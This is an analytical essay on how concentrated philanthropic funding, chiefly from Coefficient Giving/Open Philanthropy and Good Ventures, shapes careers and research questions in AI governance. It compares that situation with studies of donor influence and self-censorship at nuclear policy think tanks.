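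Zwetsloot and Levine also noted that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for technology fellows in Congress. That December, Politico reported that large technology companies were funding some of the association's AI fellows. A senator's office that can't afford a specialist may therefore have to choose between a fellow funded by a philanthropist, a fellow funded by a company and no fellow at all. Zwetsloot said he hoped governments would one day have enough experts of their own to make such programmes unnecessary.

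### A community or a canon

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues, describes more broadly how people enter the field. They argued that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, had merged into one AI safety community. Its members built the community and produced its knowledge at the same time, and each activity supported the other. The researchers examined this process in four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

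BlueDot's 2023 course fits this description well. A participant could read a forecast-oriented essay in week two, a research paper in week four and a career guide in week eight, and then choose a project on field-building, which taught how to enlarge the community. But a study of people inside a community can't show what they would have thought had they never joined. The study also describes a particular period, and by the time it appeared in spring 2024, BlueDot was already adding more readings by governments and international bodies.

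Students of economics or law don't choose their canon either. People take a course like this because they already care about its subject. In *Governance Course*, a student working through Harvard's version of the syllabus wrote that he was pessimistic about making AI safe by technical means soon enough, so he wanted to use governance to gain time. He had reached this view before he wrote about the first week's readings. The participant who copied out the 2023 list added a paper of his own to it, so he evidently wasn't just absorbing what BlueDot gave him.

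Events also explain many of the changes to the course better than a funder's preferences do. BlueDot added the White House fact sheet and the declaration from the UK's AI safety summit within about six months of their release. A course on AI policy would have looked odd without them. The later emphasis on testing and company policies likewise followed their spread in the AI industry.

But events don't explain why the course left out policing, hiring and welfare, where governments had used AI for years. A University of Notre Dame reading list included police face recognition and the low-paid workers who label data for AI. A Stanford course covers ethics, professional standards and institutional design as well as law and regulation. BlueDot's organisers chose differently, and they could defend their choice by saying that universities already taught the other subjects.

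Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that reaching students early was a smart move because their views "get locked in place for a long time". He may be right, but he offered no data. BlueDot could test this fairly cheaply by asking applicants which research question they most want to answer, then asking them again a year later. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the answers of those who took the course with the answers of those who didn't. A large difference would be evidence that the course changes people's questions rather than only attracting people who already ask them.

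### What the funder wants from training

Coefficient Giving says publicly why it pays for such programmes. *Open call*, a 2026 notice from the University of California, Santa Cruz, summarises the funder's call for "capacity-building" projects, its term for efforts to help society deal with the risks of transformative AI. The first aim is to help new people start working on those risks. The others are to support people already in the field and to contribute to public discussion of transformative AI, including its possible benefits.

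The call covers fellowships, internships, courses, conferences, local groups, podcasts and career advice. Individuals and organisations can apply, the average grant is around $300,000, and there is no deadline. Applicants can propose almost any format. A course could teach that the risks are smaller than the funder believes, but it would still have to aim to prepare people for work on transformative AI.

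A funder that wants more people in a field will naturally judge a course by how many of its graduates enter that field, so programmes have a reason to collect and display this information. BlueDot's course page lists 25 places where its alumni work. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, the United Nations and the European Commission, but also GovAI, Horizon, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving itself.

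Suppose two courses cost the same and each teach 100 people equally well. Sixty graduates of the first take jobs in AI safety or governance. Only 20 graduates of the second do, but another 40 use what they learned to supervise software in hospitals, courts and benefit offices. By the funder's stated aim, the first course has achieved three times as much. The second course's organisers could raise their figure without changing the readings, by admitting fewer people who plan to work in hospitals.

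## Careers in a field with one main funder

A graduate who finishes a fellowship in AI governance and joins a think tank may never deal with Coefficient Giving herself, but it may have paid for her fellowship, her new post and most of the posts at the organisations that might hire her next. She can apply elsewhere if she dislikes her employer, but if her research no longer interests the funder, she may have to change her topic or leave the field.

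Economists call a market with one main buyer a monopsony, and they mostly apply the term to jobs. In a town with a single hospital, a nurse who thinks her pay is too low has to move away, commute or give up nursing. The hospital doesn't need to threaten anyone, because the nurses can see what else is available.

In the textbook model, an employer with no competitors pays a wage of

w = v × e / (1 + e).

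Here v is the value of what one more worker produces. The elasticity of labour supply, e, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work for the employer grows when the employer raises pay by 1%. It is high when workers can easily go elsewhere. If e is 4, workers receive 80% of v, and if e is 1, they receive half.

A dominant research funder may have little power over pay, because AI companies want many of the same people and a philanthropist who paid badly would lose them. But a company that offers a researcher twice the salary won't necessarily let her keep studying how governments should license AI companies. She may have many job options but few that let her work on her own question. If so, the funder's power is mainly over which questions researchers study, although the standard model deals only with wages.

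### Ten employers and one funder

Suppose a field has 100 research posts at ten organisations of similar size, and one funder pays for 70 of the posts. Twenty posts fall vacant each year, including 14 that the funder pays for. A researcher who quarrels with her director can apply for all 20. If the funder stops supporting her topic, she could continue with it in at most six of them. She would compete for those six with nine people elsewhere who lost their funding for the same topic, and the employers may not want the topic either. She can apply for the other 14 if she changes her question.

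How well a researcher is protected from changes in a funder's interests depends on what other work she could do. A permanent university post is probably the safest, because the university pays her to teach and she can keep her topic when a donor loses interest. A postdoctoral researcher on a three-year grant has no such protection. Governments now employ many people who understand AI, but officials mostly work on what their ministers need. An AI company may pay more than any of these jobs, but it may also give her the least choice of subject.

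A researcher can keep both her job and her question if another donor likes the question. But some fields are losing these alternatives. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will concentrate on technical AI safety and AI governance. It will initially support work on nuclear weapons and biosecurity only where they overlap with AI. This may help a researcher in AI governance, but someone who studies nuclear weapons will have one fewer place to apply.

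A grant from a second donor doesn't always make an organisation less dependent on the first. An anonymous member of one AI safety project described applying to Open Philanthropy around the end of 2022. While the two sides were discussing the application, the project received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then approved the project's smaller budget minus exactly $200,000, so the other grant didn't increase the project's total funding. The member regretted not explaining clearly that part of the $200,000 was unrestricted and didn't have to be spent on the programme Open Philanthropy was funding. An Open Philanthropy employee wanted to know more about the case but agreed that it was generally bad to offset another funder's grant in full after agreeing to support something.

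Looking for donors also costs money. One participant in a 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' plans noted that non-profits in effective altruism often receive $200,000 for work that costs about that much. That leaves nothing for fundraising, whereas sales and marketing can make up 20 to 60% of a fast-growing company's costs.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, tried to make it easier for new donors to enter the field. He said Open Philanthropy declined to fund this work and discouraged him from doing it. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies Good Ventures, replied that he was sorry if its staff had done so, because he also wanted more donors. Another participant thought it natural for the new donors to fund the work themselves, since a programme that relied on Open Philanthropy would not be very independent.

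### Three withdrawals

When a funder suddenly stops paying, researchers find out what alternatives they have. This has happened on a large scale three times since 2022.

| Withdrawal | Money involved | Connection with AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund, November 2022 | $132 million in grants and investments by June 2022 | One of several fields, and a different funder |
| Good Ventures' exits, 2024 | Less than 5% of its annual grantmaking | Mostly related fields, with a dispute about some AI policy work |
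| Forecasting Fund, March 2026 | $15.9 million in grants in 2025 | A related field with the same funder |

The evidence consists mostly of funders' announcements and posts by people who chose to describe their own situation. None of it comes from surveys or systematic interviews of AI governance researchers, so people who quietly changed topic or left are probably missing. Useful survey questions would include who ultimately pays a researcher's salary, where they could work next that doesn't depend on that donor, and whether they have ever dropped a research question because they had no such alternative.

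### The loss of a second large donor

The FTX Future Fund briefly gave researchers another very large source of money. It belonged to the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the fund's main donor. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the fund hoped to spend $100 million to $1 billion in its first year on research and other work to "improve humanity's long-term prospects".

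The fund also let more people decide who got money. Its staff made 25 grants and investments of their own, worth about $73 million, and chose another 69, worth about $26 million, from more than 1,700 applications to an open call. The remaining 168, worth about $31 million, came from regrantors, people outside the staff whom the fund had authorised to give away its money. Someone whose idea didn't appeal to the staff could therefore try to interest a regrantor.

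FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's team, including its head, Nick Beckstead, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants. They acknowledged the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" of grantees and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities.

At least 20 researchers at leading universities had received grants of more than $100,000 each, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and university projects had received over $13 million in total. A professor who lost a project could still keep her salary, but independent researchers and the staff of small non-profits had less to fall back on.

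Some of these people turned to Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from affected grantees in its own areas of interest. Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 for individuals' career transitions and supported some organisations separately. It did not publish how many of these individuals changed topics.

Neel Nanda, a technical AI safety researcher, was able to continue his work after a Future Fund grant for a fixed period of research fell through. He applied elsewhere, and another funder gave him part of what he needed. Open Philanthropy paid the rest. He thought it extremely reasonable that Open Philanthropy had subtracted the other grant, since he wouldn't have worked for longer with more money. Open Philanthropy already wanted to support technical AI safety, so his case doesn't show what happened to people whose topics only the Future Fund liked.

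The collapse also affected other grantmakers. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund had given $15 million to Longview, which had listed Beckstead as an adviser. The two were therefore not fully independent alternatives for researchers.

FTX was a smaller competitor to the dominant funder of AI governance, so its failure is a test of what happens when such a competitor disappears. Grantees who found new money at Open Philanthropy kept their careers but became more dependent on that funder. Moskovitz later said that FTX had made him feel the number of large donors was growing. After it failed, he became preoccupied again with how few there were.

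### Good Ventures leaves several topics

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also stopped planning to enter new causes in the near term. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. It said that its leaders had too little time to engage with so many topics, and that the decision was unrelated to the value of the grantees' work.

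Habryka estimated that Good Ventures was giving away about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. By that estimate, the cuts came to at most $30 million. But an amount that is small for the funder can be most of the money in a small field. People familiar with the cuts said the affected areas included research on wild animals, on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and on digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

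Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026. The organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding, and its research on digital minds had some money but no long-term commitments. A researcher there who studied insects could therefore have a better chance of continuing her work than a colleague who studied wild birds.

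One commenter compared Good Ventures' exit to a mass layoff and asked for it to be slower. American rules require more notice when an employer dismisses many people at once, because they all start looking for similar work at the same time. Good Ventures had told the directly affected grantees before the announcement, but an organisation that hoped to apply the following year might have had no warning.

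Moskovitz said that making a grant took attention and political influence as well as money, and caused stress. He was willing to accept this for causes he felt strongly about, but he wasn't yet convinced that insects deserved money over chickens or pigs. He hoped other donors would take over the topics he was leaving. This is a reasonable way for a person to spend his own fortune, but it is hard for a researcher to prepare for, because her career can depend on how a donor she has never met feels about her subject.

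By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider grants for digital minds. But someone who had moved to another topic in 2024 might by then have had to leave a new employer and abandon a year of work to return. A short break in funding can therefore have a lasting effect on who works in a field.

### Habryka and Muehlhauser on whose money it is

The argument about Good Ventures reached AI governance in late 2024, when Luke Muehlhauser publicly addressed what he considered misconceptions about his team's funding. Readers asked whether the team could support AI policy groups on the political right. He confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such groups to other donors.

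Habryka argued that those donors rejected most of the grants recommended to them, so a group Good Ventures wouldn't support was much less likely to get money. He said this created a "large negative incentive" for founders and organisations considering more work with the right. He had a personal stake, because Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' support. The effect he described could occur without anyone at Good Ventures wanting it, because a founder who knows where most of the money comes from can work out which organisations will be easier to fund.

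Muehlhauser replied that there were too few promising projects. His team had looked for right-of-centre opportunities for years and found only a few that met its standard, although millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available. Good Ventures also supported groups that dealt regularly with Republicans, such as Horizon. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy hadn't met most of the people who could do good work in this area, partly because of its earlier choices.

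Good proposals may be scarce because there are few capable people on the right who worry about AI catastrophe, or because such people heard that Good Ventures wasn't interested and started something else. Even a large sum from other donors won't attract a founder who doesn't know about it. Another participant wanted Good Ventures to be open about what it wouldn't support, so that people deciding whether to enter a niche would know if the largest funder was closed to it. Some might then choose to earn money and donate it instead.

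The two men also disagreed about how much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka said 95% or more, and expected that to continue. Muehlhauser said this wasn't true, including for his own AI governance and policy team, but didn't give a figure. Habryka then offered to bet that the share for the whole of Open Philanthropy in 2024 was above 90%, but accepted that it might be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less about.

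Habryka counted another donor's money only to the extent that Open Philanthropy had caused the gift. When Muehlhauser pointed to an example of outside money, Habryka estimated that the project drew $20 million a year from other donors for four years. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million a year. That is less than 2% of Good Ventures' $600 million, and he estimated that reaching 5% would take three such projects.

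Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put other donors' share much higher, at about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. The difference probably comes largely from how the money is counted. That year Open Philanthropy launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which raised $104 million to spend over four years and closely resembles the project in Habryka's calculation. If other donors supplied 80% of it, as Habryka assumed, their share counts as about $83 million in the year they pledged it, but as roughly $10 million a year by his method.

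| Source of the estimate | Share from Good Ventures | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka, for 2024 | 95% or more | Giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, with other donors' gifts reduced to the part it caused |
| Berger, for 2024 | About 85% | All the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed |
| Coefficient Giving, for 2025 | About 80% | All the money that it directed |

Coefficient Giving reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. According to its figures, Good Ventures' share fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it explained that it was moving from one main philanthropic partner to several (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

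All three estimates cover every cause, from malaria to AI, so none measures how dependent an AI governance researcher is on one donor. Berger pointed out that partners have their own causes and that their money isn't interchangeable. A donor who wants to prevent lead poisoning lowers Good Ventures' share of the total but won't fund a think tank that studies AI treaties. The relevant number for careers is the share of jobs in one field that would disappear if one donor left.

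Habryka's point about incentives would also hold if Good Ventures' share of the money for AI policy work were much lower. At 60%, a founder would still have a strong reason to care what Good Ventures liked. Other donors would protect her only if they were willing to support projects it refused. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, which should weaken the incentive.

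### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Forecasting means putting probabilities on future events and later checking how accurate they were. Forecasting and AI governance are separate fields, but people in both want to know how quickly AI will advance, and both fields have depended on the same funder. Open Philanthropy launched a forecasting programme in 2024. By one observer's count, the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, made $15.9 million in grants in 2025.

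The fund then invited proposals, due by 6 February 2026, for AI tools that would improve forecasts and reasoning. It planned to award $8 to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned.

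Coefficient Giving closed the fund on 30 March but said it would continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. A forecaster who studies AI therefore still has an obvious fund to apply to. One who studies elections or epidemics may have to connect her work with AI or look for money elsewhere, although Coefficient Giving hasn't told her to change subject.

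A donor who makes risky bets in the hope of a few large successes also has to stop the ones that fail, and some forecasters thought the closure was right. One of them, who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that donors in effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He argued that they had started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve. Spending on malaria nets had saved lives and campaigns for farm animals had moved hens out of cages, but he could see no comparable result from forecasting. He suspected that forecasting kept receiving money because people in the movement enjoyed it.

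Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, answered that its work had informed important decisions by governments and AI companies, but that confidentiality prevented him from describing many of them. He wanted donors to compare forecasting with policy research, whose benefits are also hard to measure. He was unsure whether future work would have enough impact. Most of his institute's funding had gone to projects about AI, and another commenter concluded that the institute should compete with other AI safety work for money.

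The critic warned Rosenberg that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. He was right to be wary of this bias, but a funder thinking of leaving a small field may have trouble finding informed advice without it, because the people who know the work best usually earn their living from it and outsiders may know too little to judge it. If the critic was right about forecasting, some of the people who moved to other subjects because of the closure will do more good there.

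### One organisation that lost two possible funders

Ozzie Gooen started the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to build software that helps researchers make estimates. QURI maintained Guesstimate, a tool for calculations with uncertain numbers, and developed Squiggle, a programming language for the same purpose. Its donors at various times included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and a few individuals. Judged by its number of donors, QURI was less dependent on any one funder than many small organisations were.

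Most of the larger funders in effective altruism preferred technical AI safety or biological risks. Gooen said the FTX Future Fund had been interested in QURI's kind of work for a while, and later the Forecasting Fund was too, but both closed fairly quickly. Raising money was difficult even though QURI usually asked for much less than $1 million a year.

In 2026 Gooen put QURI into maintenance mode, with no full-time employees and no new research or software. He took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. Guesstimate and Squiggle will keep running, since QURI has enough committed money for at least four years of basic upkeep. Gooen kept an income and moved closer to a subject funders favoured, but he stopped doing the work he had started QURI to do.

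He did not say that the closure of the Forecasting Fund caused his move. He had recently felt short of money for computing power, had become more worried that very capable AI might arrive soon, and thought the new job would do more good. He might have accepted it even if QURI had received a generous grant. Still, a new job is easier to accept when the alternative is another year of raising money for a subject that few funders support.

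Gooen had also considered selling the software, which would have made QURI less dependent on donors. He decided that the market was small and that a business would probably have to change the product to find customers. He was also more interested in helping researchers than in serving companies. Customers, like donors, would have influenced what QURI worked on.

Someone offered to continue QURI's mission and turn it into an incubator for new projects, at a cost of about $1 million over two years. Gooen was encouraging but doubted that the money would be easy to raise. He advised studying the funding climate very closely first, because it is easy to create organisations that have no way to continue.

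## Self-censorship and selection at nuclear policy think tanks

Gooen could say publicly why he stopped his research, but an analyst who drops a topic because a donor might dislike it has good reason to keep quiet, especially if she hopes to apply to that donor again. Such self-censorship leaves little trace in publications or grant records, so researchers mostly have to ask people about it in confidence. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas did this at foreign policy think tanks for *No such thing as a free donation* (2022), which also examines who funds the think tanks' work.

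Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas wanted to explain why expert debate about nuclear weapons seemed so narrow. Most of it takes for granted some form of deterrence, the theory that nuclear weapons keep the peace because an attacker would fear retaliation. Many leading think tanks had treated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted at the UN in 2017, with indifference or hostility. The scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka had proposed that institutions get money and political support if they back the existing nuclear order and lose out if they don't, but nobody had tested this systematically.

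### The donors of 45 think tanks

Egeland and Pelopidas took the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks from the University of Pennsylvania's 2017 ranking. Many appeared on both lists, which left 53. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors, and Transparency International because it focuses narrowly on corruption. Most of the remaining 45 were in Europe and the United States, but some were in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

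The study counted companies that develop, make or maintain nuclear weapons as donors with a vested interest in them. It also counted the 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, including "nuclear umbrella states" such as Norway and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. Government money counted if it came from embassies, armed forces, or foreign or defence ministries, but not if it came from research councils or aid agencies.

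| Think tanks that listed money from | All 45 | Top ten in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons contractors | 58% | 80% |
| Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence | 91% | 90% |
| Both | 56% | 70% |

Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 took money from at least one of these sources, but the percentages give only 93%, or 42 think tanks (58% plus 91%, minus the 56% in both groups). The abstract of *No such thing as a free donation* uses the safer phrase "effectively all". The gap may come from the nine think tanks that belonged to a government or had formal links to one, since they might not list its support as a donation.

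The sums varied enormously. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the top-ranked defence think tank, disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 contractors in 2018. The RAND Corporation received well over $250 million from the US government. Other think tanks got only a small part of their budgets from these donors.

The definition is also broad. Donor lists rarely show which team received the money, so a Norwegian foreign ministry grant for a study of Arctic fishing would count. Most large Western think tanks probably have some money of this kind. The survey therefore shows only that the financial links exist, and the evidence that they affect anyone's work comes from the interviews.

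### Cancelled projects and avoided topics

In 2020 and 2021 Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine people who worked or had worked at think tanks in the sample, and four grant managers. Two of the managers had worked for governments that rely on deterrence, one worked for a contractor and one for a foundation.

Some donors cared little about the research. The contractor's manager wanted to improve the company's brand and hoped that grantees would hesitate to contradict its interests. The manager would go elsewhere for serious analysis. Other donors wanted to meet officials at think tank events or to promote a policy.

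The interviewees said outright censorship was rare. In one case, a think tank stopped a senior researcher's whole project because, the director explained, the main funder had applied pressure, and the researcher resigned. The same funder, apparently afraid of what the speakers would say, had earlier got the think tank to cancel an event. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt after its largest donor, a nuclear umbrella state, suddenly withdrew its funding. The interviewee was sure that the government was reacting to the think tank's criticism of deterrence, but this is only the interviewee's account.

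Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine considered it a problem for the field. One analyst, asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, immediately answered "all the time". Another, who studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed state, stayed away from the most controversial subjects.

A former grant manager at an umbrella state's foreign ministry described the same pressure from the donor's side. The manager said the ministry's main deterrent was its "ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". Grantees knew they might get nothing next time if they were very disloyal, so the ministry didn't need to warn them or even decide in advance what it would punish.

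Egeland and Pelopidas found that even a small donation can matter, because a think tank may need it to publish a report or keep a member of staff. A donor's share of the total budget is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a particular analyst treats that donor.

### Perspective filtering

In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a summary of the study for general readers, Egeland and Pelopidas say the most important influence is perspective filtering. Funders may have no say over what a particular analyst writes, but they largely decide which questions get attention and who has the money to write at all.

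The foreign ministry manager said, for example, that for several years the ministry had promoted cautious thinkers who favoured "step-by-step" arms control and had tried to avoid work on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which might have offended its allies. The ministry funded only the cautious analysts, but they could have believed everything they wrote all along, and supporters of the ban didn't have to stay silent.

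Filtering can happen at three levels. A think tank may hire or keep analysts with particular views, expand one research team instead of another, or grow while a rival closes. These effects can reinforce each other, because young analysts who learn the subject at the surviving think tanks hear fewer critics. Some people also filter themselves out, as did several interviewees who left their jobs because they felt they lacked intellectual freedom.

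Think tanks filter views mostly through hiring. At a panel recorded in Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas addressed the common defense that think tank analysts are sincere. He agreed that they may be, but argued that the money still has an effect if donors' expectations lead a think tank to hire people who already agree with the donors. Brett Heinz, who had co-written a report on one think tank's ties to the arms industry, said in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* that such hiring makes censorship largely unnecessary.

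Filtering is difficult to study through interviews. An analyst can remember dropping a topic, but someone who didn't get a job usually doesn't know whether their views were the reason. A study of think tank staff also misses the people who could say most about filtering, because they never entered the field.

### Whether several donors help

The interviewees disagreed about whether having many donors makes an analyst freer. One thought it did and also looked better to outsiders. Another said that donors with contradictory interests forced analysts to water down their arguments into a banal consensus, and that this partly explained why think tanks so seldom produced anything new.

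Both may be right, depending on how the donors pay. Suppose a think tank has five donors and each objects to a different topic. If all five fund the general budget and the director needs all of them, the analysts have to avoid all five topics. If each donor pays for separate projects, an analyst whose topic upsets one donor can ask the other four. But this only works if the donors disagree, and a third interviewee said that all the funders in their area held broadly the same view and that none would pay for work questioning nuclear deterrence.

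Donors can also copy each other. Michael Hartmann, who worked at the Bradley Foundation for almost 20 years, told the Quincy Institute panel that its staff were more comfortable recommending a grant when an applicant's list of other supporters included a familiar foundation. An unfamiliar one might raise questions. One funder's approval may therefore make it easier for an applicant to persuade the next.

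Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, which studies and advises think tanks, argued on the same panel that the form of funding matters more than its source. She said short project grants limit a think tank's research agenda even if they come from many donors, whereas core funding, or general support, lets it pursue its own ideas. On Think Tanks had analysed survey responses from 297 think tanks in 95 countries. Most got 30% or less of their money from any one donor, but a fifth relied on a single donor for at least 80%. Her view gets some support from one of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees, an analyst at a think tank with close ties to its main funder, who found it reassuring that the funder could not easily withdraw its money.

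### How far the evidence goes

Thirteen interviews can show how donors might influence analysts but not how often they do. Egeland and Pelopidas chose some interviewees at random and others deliberately, then asked them to suggest more people. They didn't intend the group to represent the whole sector. People with a grievance about a donor may have been more willing to talk. The figure of "all but one or two of nine" is therefore good evidence that self-censorship exists at these think tanks, but it doesn't establish what share of analysts self-censor.

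The study also had no comparison group of think tanks without such money. It could have included the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which refuses donations from governments and companies involved with nuclear weapons. But Egeland and Pelopidas suggest that donors influence even institutions like the *Bulletin*, because these take part in a debate that the donors have shaped. This may be true, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test, because disagreement between the *Bulletin* and the funded think tanks would suggest that money matters, but so could agreement.

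The narrow debate has other plausible explanations. Many analysts are former officials who expect to return to government, and the profession has its own norms about what counts as serious scholarship. Some analysts may have concluded that deterrence works. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge the influence of careers and professional norms, and they claim only to have made Craig and Ruzicka's hypothesis more plausible.

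Responsible Statecraft reports that Egeland and Pelopidas want scholars and journalists to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as public relations operations, not research organisations. But in their summary, they say that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks. The evidence is a much stronger reason to ask who paid for a report than to dismiss it. Pelopidas's research programme refuses money from both the nuclear weapons industry and anti-nuclear activists, and the European Research Council funded this study.

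### Donors with something to sell

Self-censorship could be at least as strong in a field with one philanthropic funder. The analysts feared losing their next grant, and a foundation can refuse a grant as easily as an arms company can. If the foundation is the only large donor, analysts it turns down have fewer other funders to apply to. Filtering can occur whatever the donor's motives, since any funder that chooses among applicants can favour those whose views it shares.

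The cases of censorship are less relevant to a foundation interested in AI governance, because it has less reason to suppress an awkward finding. A missile manufacturer loses sales if a government decides to buy fewer missiles, and a defence ministry has a policy to protect. Such a foundation doesn't normally earn more when a study reaches one conclusion instead of another. Critics of Open Philanthropy have pointed to its staff's ties to Anthropic, but that is a less direct interest than selling the product under discussion.

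Pelopidas told the Quincy Institute panel that a funder's conflicts of interest matter, not whether it is public or private. This seems right for censorship but too narrow for filtering, which requires only that a funder prefer some questions to others.

Nuclear policy also has donors that at least sometimes disagree. A former grant manager at a nuclear-armed state's defence ministry said that rival factions within the government had funded different think tanks to win arguments, for instance over Iran's nuclear programme. An analyst whom one faction disliked might have found support from another. A single foundation could deliberately fund people who disagree with each other, but they would all depend on its willingness to keep doing so.

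### MacArthur leaves

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity rather than an arms manufacturer, was for decades one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy research. It spent $100 million on the field between 2015 and 2020, on top of $460 million over the previous three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In early 2021 it announced that it would stop funding the field.

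The decision followed a review of whether the programme could meet its goals. The MacArthur Foundation had wanted a stronger and more stable system of nuclear controls by 2025 and an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030, and it no longer saw a way to achieve either. Other foundations had left for similar reasons. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, writes that the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew after concluding in the 1990s that grants had little opportunity to change policy, and that the Hewlett Foundation left more recently for lack of measurable progress. Funders who judge research by policy results may leave when governments stop listening to researchers, even if the research is good.

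Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur provided about $15 million of the field's $47 million a year in private funding, or roughly a third, although MacArthur's own estimate was about 45%. Toma, who had long worked with peace and security funders, calculated that the gap after 2023 would be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million. She still expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She was urging new donors to enter the field, so she had reason to stress the danger.

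Egeland and Pelopidas expected MacArthur's exit to increase the relative influence of arms companies and governments. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes militarised foreign policy and criticises this kind of funding, found that over five years leading American foreign policy think tanks received at least $35 million from defence companies and $110 million from foreign governments, or $7 million and $22 million a year. The true totals may be higher, because more than a third of the think tanks disclosed nothing about their donors. But those sums cover every subject, whereas MacArthur's $15 million a year was for nuclear work alone. MacArthur therefore probably mattered more to nuclear specialists than any single contractor did, and its exit affects the balance of influence more than its share of think tanks' total income would suggest.

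### The last grants and the funders who remain

MacArthur spent about $30 million more before leaving. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by three members of its staff (Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater), lists the aims of these final grants, one of which was to establish a research network "to challenge nuclear deterrence theory". The foundation had nothing to gain financially from the findings, but it clearly hoped the research would go in a particular direction.

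Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* identifies Chatham House, a London think tank in Egeland and Pelopidas's sample, as one of the grantees. Chatham House had disclosed at least $223,000 from companies that work on nuclear weapons. That money evidently did not prevent it from accepting a project that questioned deterrence. The project may have needed a donor with different preferences. A second funder can weaken a filter in this way even if the first one stays.

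The MacArthur Foundation allotted $4.3 million to this research. According to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), two years was too short for grantees to produce much rigorous scholarship. They had brought in people with more varied views, but grantees and experts said deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed.

MacArthur gave a larger sum, $12.8 million, to ten established organisations as flexible support while they looked for other donors. Nearly half had found some replacement money by the time of the evaluation, but most of the ten still worried about continuing their work as before. A few grantees in another part of the programme noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If these newcomers also had different research interests,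 the loss of money would have narrowed the range of research questions in the field, even though MacArthur had tried to broaden it.

The remaining foundations now make some of their grants together. Carnegie Corporation of New York, whose *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes it as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, formed a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. The consortium started with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview supported ten of the 12 projects and Carnegie eight.

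A joint call lets applicants write one proposal instead of four, but it may also reduce the number of independent judgments. Applicants the consortium rejects can still approach its members separately, though those members may already have seen and rejected the idea.

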